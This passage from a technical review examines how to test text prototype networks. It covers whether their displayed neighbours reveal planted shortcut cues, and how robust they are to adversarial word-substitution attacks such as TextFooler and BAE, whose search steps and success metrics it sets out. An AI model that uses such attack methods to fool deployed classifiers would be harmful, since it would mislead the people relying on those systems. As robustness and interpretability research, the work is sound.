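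The cue is hardest to detect when it affects the prediction through a prototype whose displayed neighbours don't contain it. Fine-tuning can give "#1" the same effect on the encoder's vector as a word of praise. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that fine-tuning ordinary classifiers moved spurious words next to genuine sentiment words. A prototype in that region activates for both praise and "#1". If texts with ordinary praise outnumber texts with the cue by five to one, most of the displayed neighbours will contain only praise, and the explanation will look sensible.

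### What a displayed text leaves open

Even a neighbour that contains the cue doesn't identify it, because the text's topic or tone could also have brought it close to the prototype. The way networks choose neighbours adds to the problem. Das and colleagues rank training texts by their distance from a prototype, and that distance covers every direction in the encoder's space. The decision may depend on far fewer. In the simplest network, with squared distances and one prototype per class, only a text's position along the line between the two prototypes affects the label. Let $a_i$ be the difference between text $i$ and the positive prototype along this line, and $b_i$ the difference at right angles to it. Then

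$$\lVert e_i-p_{\text{pos}}\rVert^2=a_i^2+\lVert b_i\rVert^2.$$

The standard version of BERT uses 768 dimensions, and $b_i$ covers 767 of them. A text can therefore be one of the nearest neighbours mainly because it matches the prototype's topic or style, even if neither affects the label. With more prototypes, the decision depends on more directions, but the ranking still uses all 768 dimensions.

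Planting the cue gives readers an unintended hint. Many synthetic labels contradict the wording, so a prototype that stands for a positive cue should display complaints among the neighbours labelled positive. A reader might notice these before noticing "#1". Real ratings such as "9/10" don't provide this hint, because reviewers who write them usually praise the film as well. A network whose prototypes reveal an artificial cue may therefore still fail to reveal a natural one.

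### Evidence from training examples

No one appears to have published an experiment that plants a cue in a text prototype network and scores whether the prototypes reveal it. The closest evidence comes from another self-explaining model and from ordinary classifiers whose predictions researchers explained with training examples.

*A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) applies the protocol by Bastings and colleagues to a model that explains its predictions by labelling spans of the text. The model reached 100% accuracy on the synthetic test, but the share of its four top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue fell as training went on. The paper's explanation is that about half of the planted labels agree with the wording by chance, so a span of ordinary text can outrank the cue as the model learns what the words mean.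 A prototype network could change in the same way, so the tester should score the finished network and separately examine texts where the cue and the wording conflict.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, used displayed neighbours to find a shortcut nobody had planted. They trained BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs for natural language inference, then retrieved the training pairs closest to each test pair in BERT's last layer. In one test pair, the first sentence describes a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second states that his feet are off the ground. BERT misclassified the pair as a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions that described purple clothing. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT associated colours with contradiction. LIME, a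 method that scores words by altering the input, also ranked the colour words as important.

The neighbours alone would have been weak evidence. The first sentences in this dataset are photo captions, which often describe clothes. If half of the contradictions mentioned a colour, all four neighbours would mention one by chance one time in sixteen. The list can also be read as something other than "colours", since all four neighbours mentioned purple and the test pair did not.

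In a second example, Rajani and colleagues compared BERT trained on the original dataset with BERT trained on an enlarged one, for which crowdworkers had made small edits that changed the labels. For one test pair, the prediction changed from neutral to contradiction after training on the enlarged dataset. The four nearest pairs had all lacked the word "not" in their second sentence under the original training, but the four nearest under the new training all contained it. Because the test pair was the same, this suggests that the change came from something BERT learned from the added data.

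To check whether the retrieved texts matter to the model, Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that the search had retrieved most often and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random pairs. This suggests that the search picks neighbours that matter to the model, but it doesn't show what those neighbours have in common.

### How often neighbours expose a rating

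Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured detection directly, using the film-review classifier that relied on ratings. They compared choosing training texts by influence, which estimates how much a training text affected a prediction, with choosing them by similarity, which uses the Euclidean distance between vectors, much as ProtoTEx does. They also scored words with gradients, which measure how much the output changes with small changes in a word's vector, and with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

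Pezeshkpour and colleagues had each method produce five tokens for each of 100 test reviews that contained a rating, and counted a success if any token was a number from 1 to 10. The combined methods first selected training reviews and then looked for important words inside them. One version trained a word classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, to distinguish the most similar (or influential) training texts from the least, and used its highest-weighted words as the explanation.

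The same table gives results for lexical overlap, a shortcut in which a model predicts entailment because the second sentence reuses words from the first. For this cue, a success meant that the top token in a training pair appeared in both sentences.

| Method | Ratings | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Influence alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| Gradients on the test text | 64% | Not applicable |
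| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78% | Not applicable |
| Similarity plus gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity plus integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity plus word classifier | 99% | Not applicable |
| Influence plus gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence plus integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Influence plus word classifier | 48% | Not applicable |

A reader might still find a rating in the reviews selected by influence alone, despite the 0%. To get five tokens without a word-scoring method, Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted the words in the influential reviews, weighting them all equally, and common words dominate such a count. They report no rate for similarity alone on the ratings, which would have been the closest match to a prototype's displayed neighbours.

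The 99% for similarity combined with a word classifier suggests that the neighbours contain evidence of the rating, but the combined methods used the top and bottom 10% of 5,000 training reviews, or 500 of each, which is far more text than a prototype display shows. The least similar reviews probably had mostly the opposite label, so the classifier may have picked up ratings because they separate positive from negative reviews in general. A statistic computed from the training data without any model already ranked a number among the five tokens most related to the label. A tester who adapts this method should compare a prototype's neighbours with other texts of the same class.

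Highlighting words in the test text failed for lexical overlap. The test pairs came from HANS, where every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, so any word highlighted in the second sentence would be a shared word. Training pairs contain both shared and unshared words, so highlighting words in the training text can distinguish between them.

Two more cases fit the same pattern. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues read the tweets that had most influenced a hate-speech classifier, they noticed nothing odd, but word scores pointed to punctuation and to tokens such as "white" and "you". For a model that answers yes-or-no questions, reading the most influential training questions was enough to reveal the cue, because they often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing this to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only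 23% changed. Reading whole training texts thus revealed the cue when it was the form of a question or the relation between two sentences, but not when it was a single token among many.

A small user study suggests the same. Nine graduate students experienced with similar models looked for planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews. Each student did three tasks, each with a different cue and a different kind of explanation. Each task showed explanations for ten misclassified reviews, and students could also test the model on their own texts.

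| Explanation | Cues identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only whole training reviews gave up early. With nine sessions per method, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance, but 3.7% is low enough to raise concern about any display of long, unmarked texts. The result may not apply exactly to prototypes, because the neighbours of one prototype are all close to the same point, whereas influential reviews need not resemble one another.

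### When the reader does not know the cue

A tester who planted "#1" will find it in a list of neighbours because they know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied people and situations without this knowledge. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. To confirm that a model used the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if less than 10% moved for every cue and class.

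One of the tested explanations ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the cue, the top-ranked training images contained it more often for a model that relied on the cue than for a normal model, and this held for all three cues. When the test image lacked the cue, the two models' rankings did not differ significantly. Detection therefore depended on choosing a test image with the cue, which a person can do deliberately only if they already suspect that cue.

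The comparison was blunt because it used the share of top-ranked images that belonged to the test image's class. Two rankings can contain different images and still have the same share. Adebayo and colleagues themselves warn that the measure can create false confidence, because a model that relies on a hospital tag may rank many images of the correct class at the top.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some were told about possible cues. Among those who weren't, people who saw no explanation gave both the normal and the cue-reliant model a median of 4, while people who saw influential training images gave both a median of 3. The images made participants more sceptical, but no better at telling the two models apart. Being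 told about the cues didn't help people who saw training images, whose median was still 3 for both models.

Prototype networks avoid part of this difficulty because a prototype's displayed neighbours stay the same for every input, and only the selection of prototypes changes. A reader can go through all 10 or 20 prototypes of a small network without picking an input that contains the cue. This is hardly practical with 1,000 prototypes, and in either case the reader still has to notice what the texts share.

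In a reply, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) proposed *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They objected that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues have different units for different kinds of explanation. They also asked whether explanations contain information about an unknown cue that people fail to see. For each cue, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier on the explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether a model relied on the cue. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where chance is 0.5.

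The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were ideal, its average loss in bits would be

$$\ell=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{reliant}},E_{\text{normal}}),$$

where $E_{\text{reliant}}$ and $E_{\text{normal}}$ are the distributions of the explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

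Accuracy for influential training images was well above chance. On a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes, it was 0.887 for a planted square, 0.881 for a stripe and 0.795 for noise. On three-dimensional shapes, it was 0.675, 0.867 and 0.703, respectively. Accuracy was above 0.5 even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. For the planted square, accuracy for these images was 0.860 on the first dataset and 0.615 on the second.

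These results are compatible with the human study. The second classifier had learned from 70 models known to rely on the same cue, so the cue was unknown only in that nobody had described it. A person given a single network has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues didn't test people, and they accept that people may be unable to see much of the information.

Both designs could be adapted to text prototypes. The tester could train a classifier on the displays of many networks, some with the cue and some without, to measure whether the displayed neighbours carry any information about it. To measure whether people can use that information, the tester could show readers the displays of the planted and control networks, without saying which is which, and ask what the texts of each prototype have in common. The control network is essential because readers who name a suspicious word equally often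 for both networks are guessing.

### Highlighting words inside a prototype

If whole texts hide a single token, an obvious remedy is to mark the words that matter in each displayed neighbour. Proto-lm, the network by Xie and colleagues, does this with attention. It computes a score $\nu_t$ from the vector $h_t$ of each token, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the weighted vectors:

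$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(\nu_t)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\nu_s)},\qquad f(x)=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t.$$

The display shades each word by its weight $\alpha_t$. These weights depend only on the text, so a neighbour has the same highlights whichever prototype or input the network compares it with. A heavily weighted "9/10" makes up a large share of the text's vector, but the match with the prototype may depend on other words, because the vector $h_t$ for "9/10" could point in a direction unrelated to the prototype. Xie and colleagues tested the faithfulness of proto-lm by removing prototypes rather than words, so their results don't show whether the highlights mark the words behind a match.

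Attention can also favour words for reasons unrelated to the task. Friedrich and colleagues tried using an attention layer to choose the words that Proto-Trex compares with its prototypes, and found that it tended to pick punctuation and stop words such as "the". An invented token like "#1" might attract attention for similar reasons, so the tester should also check how often the control network highlights that token.

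To find the important words in a prototype's text, the method in *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) tries deleting each word in turn and removes the one whose loss most reduces the similarity to the input. It repeats this until ten words are gone, then highlights the smallest group of removed words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop in similarity. The highlights in a prototype can therefore change from one input to the next, as they should if the match depends on different words.

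The deletion method makes most sense when projection has replaced the prototype vector with the vector of its displayed text, as in the network by Fanconi and colleagues. If projection only labels the prototype with a neighbouring text, deleting words from that text changes the text's vector but not the prototype. The tester can then measure how the deletions change the text's similarity to the prototype, which shows why the text represents it.

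Fanconi and colleagues evaluated the highlights on short film reviews. Removing the highlighted words from the input lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for an older model that selects its own key words. Keeping only the highlighted words lowered it by 2.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the older model. However, the researchers tested only words in the input, not the words highlighted inside prototypes, which would have to expose a cue.

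The method is also slow. Removing ten words from a 230-token review takes 230 trials in the first round, 229 in the second and so on, for a total of 2,255 encoder runs per pair of texts. A 20-token sentence needs only 155. For long reviews, gradients are an alternative that needs less computation, and combining similarity with gradients found 84% of the ratings in the experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues.

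Planted cues make it possible to score any of these highlights with precision at $k$. For a displayed neighbour that contains the cue, this is

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{\text{number of cue tokens among the top }k\text{ words}}{k}.$$

The tester sets $k$ to the number of tokens in the cue, so that a perfect highlighter scores 1. Random highlighting would score $k/L$ on average in a text with $L$ tokens, or about 0.004 for a single-token cue in a 230-token review.

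The deletion method needs more care when the cue is an ordered pair. If a text has "#1" before "#0", deleting "#1" destroys the order, so then deleting "#0" may have no further effect. The method could then rank an ordinary word second and score 0.5, even though it found the cue. Deleting both tokens together and comparing the drop with the drop from deleting random pairs of words avoids this problem.

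Precision covers only the neighbours that contain the cue, so the tester also has to report how many do. If three of five neighbours contain it and the highlighter ranks it first in half of such texts, a reader will see it highlighted in 1.5 of the five on average.

### Counting the cue among the neighbours

To find out whether a prototype displays the cue more often than chance would explain, the tester needs to know how common the cue is. Suppose one sixth of the positive training texts contain it. This is the share that a single-token cue reaches when the tester enlarges a balanced dataset by 20%. If a positive prototype had nothing to do with the cue and its five displayed neighbours were independent random draws from the class, the number of neighbours $X$ with the cue would follow a binomial distribution:

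$$P(X=r)=\binom{5}{r}\left(\frac16\right)^r\left(\frac56\right)^{5-r}.$$

| Neighbours with the cue | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.60 |
| At least 2 | 0.20 |
| At least 3 | 0.035 |
| At least 4 | 0.0033 |
| All 5 | 0.00013 |

A single neighbour containing "#1" is therefore no evidence that the prototype stands for it, while four out of five would be strong evidence. Finding "#1" in none of the five is weak evidence that the prototype doesn't stand for it, since this would happen by chance with probability 0.40.

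The baseline must be the cue's frequency in the class, not in the whole dataset. The prototype's neighbours are mostly positive texts, so they would contain a positive cue more often than the dataset as a whole even if the prototype represented only praise. Using the whole-dataset frequency of one twelfth would give a probability of 0.0002 that four or more neighbours contain the cue, which is about 15 times too small.

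Chance matches also become more likely as the number of prototypes grows. With 10 positive prototypes, the probability that at least one has the cue in four or more of its five neighbours by chance is about 3%. With 500, as in a proto-lm model with 1,000 prototypes and two classes, it is 81%, and the probability that at least one has the cue in all five is about 6%. The tester can reduce these chance matches by ranking more neighbours than the reader sees. If the tester ranks ten, the probability that any of the 500 prototypes has the cue in eight or more by chance is only about 1%.

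These figures assume independent neighbours, which real neighbours are not. They lie close together because they share topics, phrases or length, and two prototypes may display the same texts. The planting protocol adds near-duplicates, since each synthetic text starts as a copy of an original. A permutation test is safer. It keeps all vectors, prototypes and lists of neighbours as they are, and proceeds as follows:

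1. Count the neighbours with the cue for each prototype and record the highest count.
2. Shuffle the marks that say which texts contain the cue among all training texts of the class, and record the highest count again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times, for example 9,999 times. If $b$ of the shuffled counts are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

Each shuffle uses the real lists, so the test accounts for shared neighbours and the number of prototypes, but it still treats all texts in the class as interchangeable. If ratings occur mainly in long reviews, a prototype for long reviews will display many ratings even if the network does not use them. Shuffling only among texts of similar length and topic reduces this problem.

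The tester should also run the count on the control network, since a pretrained encoder may place texts with "#1" close together just because the token is unusual. If the control network's prototypes display the cue as often as the planted network's, the count reflects how the encoder groups texts and is not evidence about the shortcut.

For an unknown cue, the tester can count candidate patterns instead, such as the 172 from the search by Ravuru and Srivastava. With 20 prototypes, this requires 3,440 counts. If every pattern occurred in one sixth of the texts, about 11 or 12 of these counts would reach four out of five by chance. The permutation test can allow for this if the tester keeps each text's marks together in every shuffle and records the most extreme result across all patterns and prototypes. Because some patterns are more common than others, the tester should compare binomial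 probabilities instead of raw counts.

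## Attacking the predictions with word edits

A tester can try adversarial edits on an already trained network, whereas planting a cue requires training a new one. The tester then compares the network's explanations for the original and edited text. The value of that comparison depends on how an algorithm found the edit and whether the edit preserved the text's meaning.

### How the search works

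A black-box attack uses only the class probabilities that a network returns. It doesn't need the weights or the prototypes, so it runs on a text prototype network without changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a widely used one called TextFooler. It works in five steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls. For a text $x$ with correct class $y$, the importance of word $i$ is $I_i=P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion already changes the label, add the rise in the new class's probability.
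2. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 substitutes from a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together. Keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Put each substitute into the text and query the network. Discard a substitute if a separate sentence encoder rates the new text as too different.
5. If any remaining substitute flips the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the correct class's probability most and repeat from step 3 with the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

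TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. The reviews averaged 215 words, and the attack replaced 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review, using 1,134 queries for each. The word ranking in the first two steps matters a lot. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in short film reviews but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

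Changing one word can be enough to reverse a model's prediction. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", for which BERT's prediction reversed when "film" was changed to "films".

The main robustness study of text prototype networks, by Sourati and colleagues, used TextFooler and four other attacks:

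| Attack | What it changes | How it picks the target | Where the change comes from | How it tries to keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | Effect of deleting the word | Nearest synonyms in a set of word vectors | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
| PWWS | Words | Word's importance combined with the effect of its best swap | Synonyms | Only synonyms allowed |
| BAE | Words | Effect of deleting the word | BERT fills in a masked position | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
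| TextBugger | Characters and words | Important sentences first, then words in them | Added spaces, deleted or swapped letters, lookalike characters, similar words | Text stays readable |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | Scores for each token | Simple changes to letters | Few characters changed |

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) was a response to TextFooler, which tends to choose synonyms that don't suit the sentence. For example, a synonym list might replace "poor" with "broke" in a complaint about restaurant service. BAE uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, but they may not have the same meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad", and the attack then relies on the similarity filter to reject it.

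### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an edit that makes the prediction wrong. With $x_i'$ for the edited version of text $x_i$ and $\hat y$ for the network's prediction,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{i:\hat y(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ \hat y(x_i')\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i:\hat y(x_i)=y_i\}}.$$

Some papers, such as *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), divide by the whole test set instead of by the texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. TextFooler lowers BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, which gives a success rate of $(90.9-13.6)/90.9=85.0\%$ over the correctly classified texts and 77.3% over the whole test set. Dividing by the whole test set favours inaccurate networks, because an attack can't succeed on a text that the network already gets wrong. This matters for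 prototype networks such as Proto-Trex, whose prototype layer lowered its accuracy by several points.

The percentage of words perturbed is the average share of words that the attack had to change. A higher figure should indicate a more robust network, but the measure is biased if it covers only successful attacks. A network that resists all the difficult attacks is then scored only on the easy ones, which need few changes, so it can score worse than a network that every attack fools.

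Attacks also differ in whether they query the network under test. In a targeted attack, the algorithm searches for edits that fool that network. In a static attack, the tester collects edits that fooled other networks and measures the new network's accuracy on the edited texts. Static edits are the same for every network, which makes comparisons simple, but they may miss a network's particular weaknesses. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that, of the attacks it compared, TextFooler produced the edits that transferred worst to other models.

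### Prototype networks against the same encoders without prototypes

Sourati and colleagues compared each prototype network with an ordinary classifier built on the same pretrained encoder, which was BART, BERT or ELECTRA. In both, they trained only the encoder's last layer, because the prototype networks did not converge when all the layers were trained. The three main datasets were IMDB, AG News (news articles in four categories) and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries in nine classes).

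For the targeted test, the goal was 800 successful edits per attack. Test texts alone can't have provided that many in every case, because at the lowest success rate, 7.7%, 800 successes would take about 10,400 attempts, and AG News has only 7,600 test articles.

For the static test, they attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), again seeking 800 successes per attack, and kept the texts on which the attack had fooled all three models. For the BAE attack on DBPedia, for example, this left 347 original entries with three edited versions of each. They also used 148 edited film-review sentences from AdvGLUE, a benchmark whose creators had filtered the edits automatically and with human judges.

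The prototype networks came in many versions. Sourati and colleagues tried two distance functions, five numbers of prototypes from 2 to 64, and three values for each of three loss weights, which makes $2\times5\times3^3=270$ possible settings per encoder and dataset. They report results for the best settings and for the average over all settings. The table gives some of the targeted success rates:

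| Dataset | Encoder | Attack | Without prototypes | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BART | TextFooler | 100.0% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| IMDB | BERT | TextFooler | 99.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| AG News | BART | TextFooler | 76.5% | 62.2% | 76.2% |
| AG News | BERT | TextFooler | 88.8% | 70.5% | 82.1% |
| AG News | BART | BAE | 14.8% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| AG News | ELECTRA | DeepWordBug | 89.5% | 34.9% | 50.4% |
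| DBPedia | BERT | DeepWordBug | 24.8% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| DBPedia | ELECTRA | TextFooler | 75.3% | 35.6% | 46.5% |

With the best settings, attacks succeeded less often against the prototype network than against the other kind of network in all 45 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack, by 22 percentage points on average. The extra robustness barely affected accuracy on unedited texts from these datasets, where the two kinds of network differed by at most 0.8 points. The prototype networks were still very vulnerable. On IMDB, the one with BART classified 97.3% of the original reviews correctly, but TextFooler fooled it on almost three quarters of those.

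### Do the best settings exaggerate the advantage?

Sourati and colleagues chose the best settings by robustness, so they compared the best of as many as 270 results with the result of a single ordinary classifier. Even if all 270 networks were equally robust, chance in the sample of texts would make the best result look better than the average. With 800 successful attacks at a success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the best of 270 independent results would be about 4 points below the mean. For TextFooler on AG News with BERT, the difference between the average and the best was 11.6 points. Sampling error therefore explains only part of the difference, but random differences between training runs may also contribute.

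The averages over all settings involve no such selection. They shrink the advantage under targeted attacks from 22 points to 12, but the prototype networks still have the lower success rate in 44 of the 45 combinations and tie in the other. On the other two measures, the advantage disappears:

| Measure | Prototype network better, best settings | Prototype network better, average over settings |
|---|---|---|
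| Accuracy under static attacks | 93.7% of conditions | 31.2% of conditions |
| Words perturbed in targeted attacks | 71.0% of conditions | 31.0% of conditions |

Averaged over all 48 static conditions, the prototype networks were 4.7 points more accurate than the ordinary classifiers with the best settings but 2.8 points less accurate with average settings.

The split between targeted and static results may arise because some settings produce poor classifiers. A network with two prototypes, for instance, has little chance of separating nine classes. Static accuracy counts all of such a network's errors, including those it would have made on the original text, whereas the attack success rate excludes texts that the network misclassified before any edits. On IMDB, the average ELECTRA prototype network scored 79.9% on PWWS's static edits, compared with 94.6% for ELECTRA without prototypes.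 This suggests that some settings, which a sensible user would have discarded, failed outright.

The prototype networks may be less robust than they appear under the targeted attacks. These attacks rank words by small changes in probability. If a prototype layer makes the probabilities flatter or more extreme, the ranking may become less reliable, causing the attack to miss edits that would have worked. Static edits would still expose the weakness because they don't depend on the probabilities of the network under test.

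Two more measurements would help distinguish these explanations. The tester can restrict static accuracy to texts that the network classified correctly before editing, which removes the effect of poor classifiers. The tester can also try edits that fooled the ordinary classifier with the same encoder on the prototype network. If many of them work on texts where the targeted attack failed, the attack's search missed edits that work.

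To estimate the advantage fairly, a tester would choose the settings by accuracy on unedited validation texts and then attack the chosen network once. The result would probably lie between the best and average figures. The choice of settings matters, since tight clustering and very few prototypes both made the networks less robust.

The prototype networks got their best static result on AdvGLUE. With average settings, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 37.6% for BART, from 42.0% to 47.1% for BERT and from 44.3% to 56.4% for ELECTRA. With only 148 sentences, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the BERT difference could easily be due to chance. However, human judges had checked these edits, and the prototype networks with BART and BERT did better on them despite being less accurate on the original sentences.

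### Why a prototype layer might help

Sourati and colleagues attribute the robustness to how prototype networks classify texts. In their account, an ordinary network separates classes with flat boundaries that are prone to noise, while a prototype network compares a text with points that act as class centres.

The arithmetic gives this explanation less support than it seems to. Take two classes and squared distances, and let $v_j=w_{+,j}-w_{-,j}$ be the difference between the two weights of prototype $j$. For a text with vector $e$, the gap between the class scores is

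$$\sum_j v_j\lVert e-p_j\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)\lVert e\rVert^2-2\,e\cdot\sum_j v_jp_j+\sum_j v_j\lVert p_j\rVert^2.$$

The boundary lies where the gap is zero. If the $v_j$ add up to zero, the first term vanishes and the boundary is flat, as in an ordinary classifier. Otherwise, it is a sphere. This holds for both two and 64 prototypes. With cosine similarity, the boundary is flat if all vectors have the same length. Unsquared distances allow more complicated shapes.

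The shape of the boundary therefore can't be the whole explanation for these common designs. The additional losses may change how the last layer of the encoder arranges the texts, for example by leaving wider gaps between classes. One could test this by training the encoder with the prototype losses, replacing the prototype layer with an ordinary linear one and repeating the attack.

### Adversarial training data and large language models

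Training on edited texts is a more direct defence. Sourati and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of the ordinary classifiers and ran the static tests again. These classifiers beat the prototype networks in 71.2% of conditions, even with the prototype networks at their best settings. On DBPedia they won all 15 comparisons. The added examples came from the same attacks used in the tests, so the classifiers had already been trained on similar edits.

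The exception was ELECTRA on AG News, where the prototype network outperformed the classifier with extra training data under all five attacks. Under BAE, it scored 64.6%, against 55.0% for the classifier. Sourati and colleagues don't report results for a prototype network trained on edited texts, so it remains unclear whether combining the two defences would work better than either alone.

They also tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, two large language models from 2024, and found that at least one prototype network did better than both in every static condition. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and it was always a poor test of robustness. GPT-4o scored 71.4% on the original AG News articles but 79.9% on the static edits from TextFooler, so the edits can hardly explain its low score. The language models received a list of categories and no examples, while the smaller networks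 had learned from thousands of labelled articles what each category covers in this dataset.

### Do the edits keep the meaning?

Sourati and colleagues checked that the edits kept the meaning by comparing the original and edited texts with an OpenAI embedding model. The average similarity was 0.97 (standard deviation 0.01). This number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the model might give a similar score to a long review and a copy with "good" changed to "bad".

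Garg and Ramakrishnan found that texts with higher similarity scores can convey the intended sentiment less clearly. One version of BAE only replaces words, and another also inserts new ones. A sentence encoder scored the second version's texts as closer to the originals on all the sentiment datasets, but human annotators recognised the intended sentiment in them less often. Across three datasets, annotators recognised it in 84% to 85% of the texts with only replacements, 79% to 84% of the texts with both kinds of change, 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts and 90% to 96% of the original texts.

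The answer also depends on what the judges are asked. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether TextFooler's edits of short film reviews were similar to the originals, and the average score was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words match, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits, one of which changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, averaged 3.28, well below 4 ("agree").

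Morris and colleagues then tightened the filters until people agreed on average, or very nearly agreed, that the edits preserved the meaning. This required a minimum similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, along with a grammar check. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The word filter accounted for most of the drop, since removing it alone brought the IMDB rate back to 87.1%.

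Sourati and colleagues ran their attacks with TextAttack, a toolkit whose standard version of TextFooler is much more lenient. It accepts swapped words with a similarity as low as 0.5. Its sentence filter, whose threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.88, compares a 15-word window of each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes of meaning can accumulate over a series of swaps. Many of the successful edits would probably fail the stricter filters, and nobody has measured how much of the prototype networks' advantage would remain.

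On IMDB with BART, TextFooler fooled the ordinary classifier every time, changing 5.9% of the words. It fooled the best prototype network 73.1% of the time, changing 13.6% of the words. An attack that replaces more words is more likely to damage the meaning. Because attacks on the prototype network change more words, a limit on the number of changes would probably protect it more than the ordinary classifier.

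Invalid edits may also distort the static test. On AG News, TextFooler was the strongest targeted attack against the ordinary BART classifier and BAE the weakest. The order reversed in the static test, where BART scored 85.8% on TextFooler's edits and 53.2% on BAE's. An edit that fools three networks and then a fourth may exploit a weakness they share, but it may also have changed the article so much that it belongs in another category.

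Writing the edits by hand doesn't remove the problem. According to *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people's word substitutions read no more naturally and preserved sentiment no better than those of the best algorithms. A more practical method is to let an algorithm make the edits and have people check a sample. If they accept 80% of the successful edits, a success rate of 73.1% becomes 58.5%. This is a lower limit, because the attack stopped at the first edit that worked. Where people rejected that edit, the attack might have found a valid one if it had continued.

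### Robustness tests from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated the experiments by Sourati and colleagues on other prototype networks. *Prototype Language Models* focuses on tracing predictions to training data and suppressing unwanted behaviour. But researchers still use the old attacks. *S-GBT* (2026) tests a new defence against PWWS and two other word attacks. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) used TextFooler, DeepWordBug and a relative of BAE to fool RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer encoder.

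To detect edited texts, Tuck and Verma masked one word at a time and measured how far the text's vector moved. On average, it moved 1.9 times as far for successfully attacked texts as for ordinary ones, even when they chose the masked words at random. They didn't test prototype networks, but their result suggests that deleting almost any word from an attacked text will move its vector farther than in an ordinary text. A tester who deletes words to find out which ones matter therefore needs a baseline from the same text.

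The closest newer work, *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), replaces a language model's attention mechanism, which normally passes information between words, with channels that each belong to a learned prototype vector. The model, ProtoT, predicts the next word, so it has no class scores and attack success rates don't apply. Yordanov and colleagues instead collected 3,500 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, in seven categories such as synonyms and typos, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for the two sentences in each pair. They also changed the meaning of sentences, for example by negating them, which should change the predictions.

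| Edit | ProtoT | LLaMA-style transformer | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
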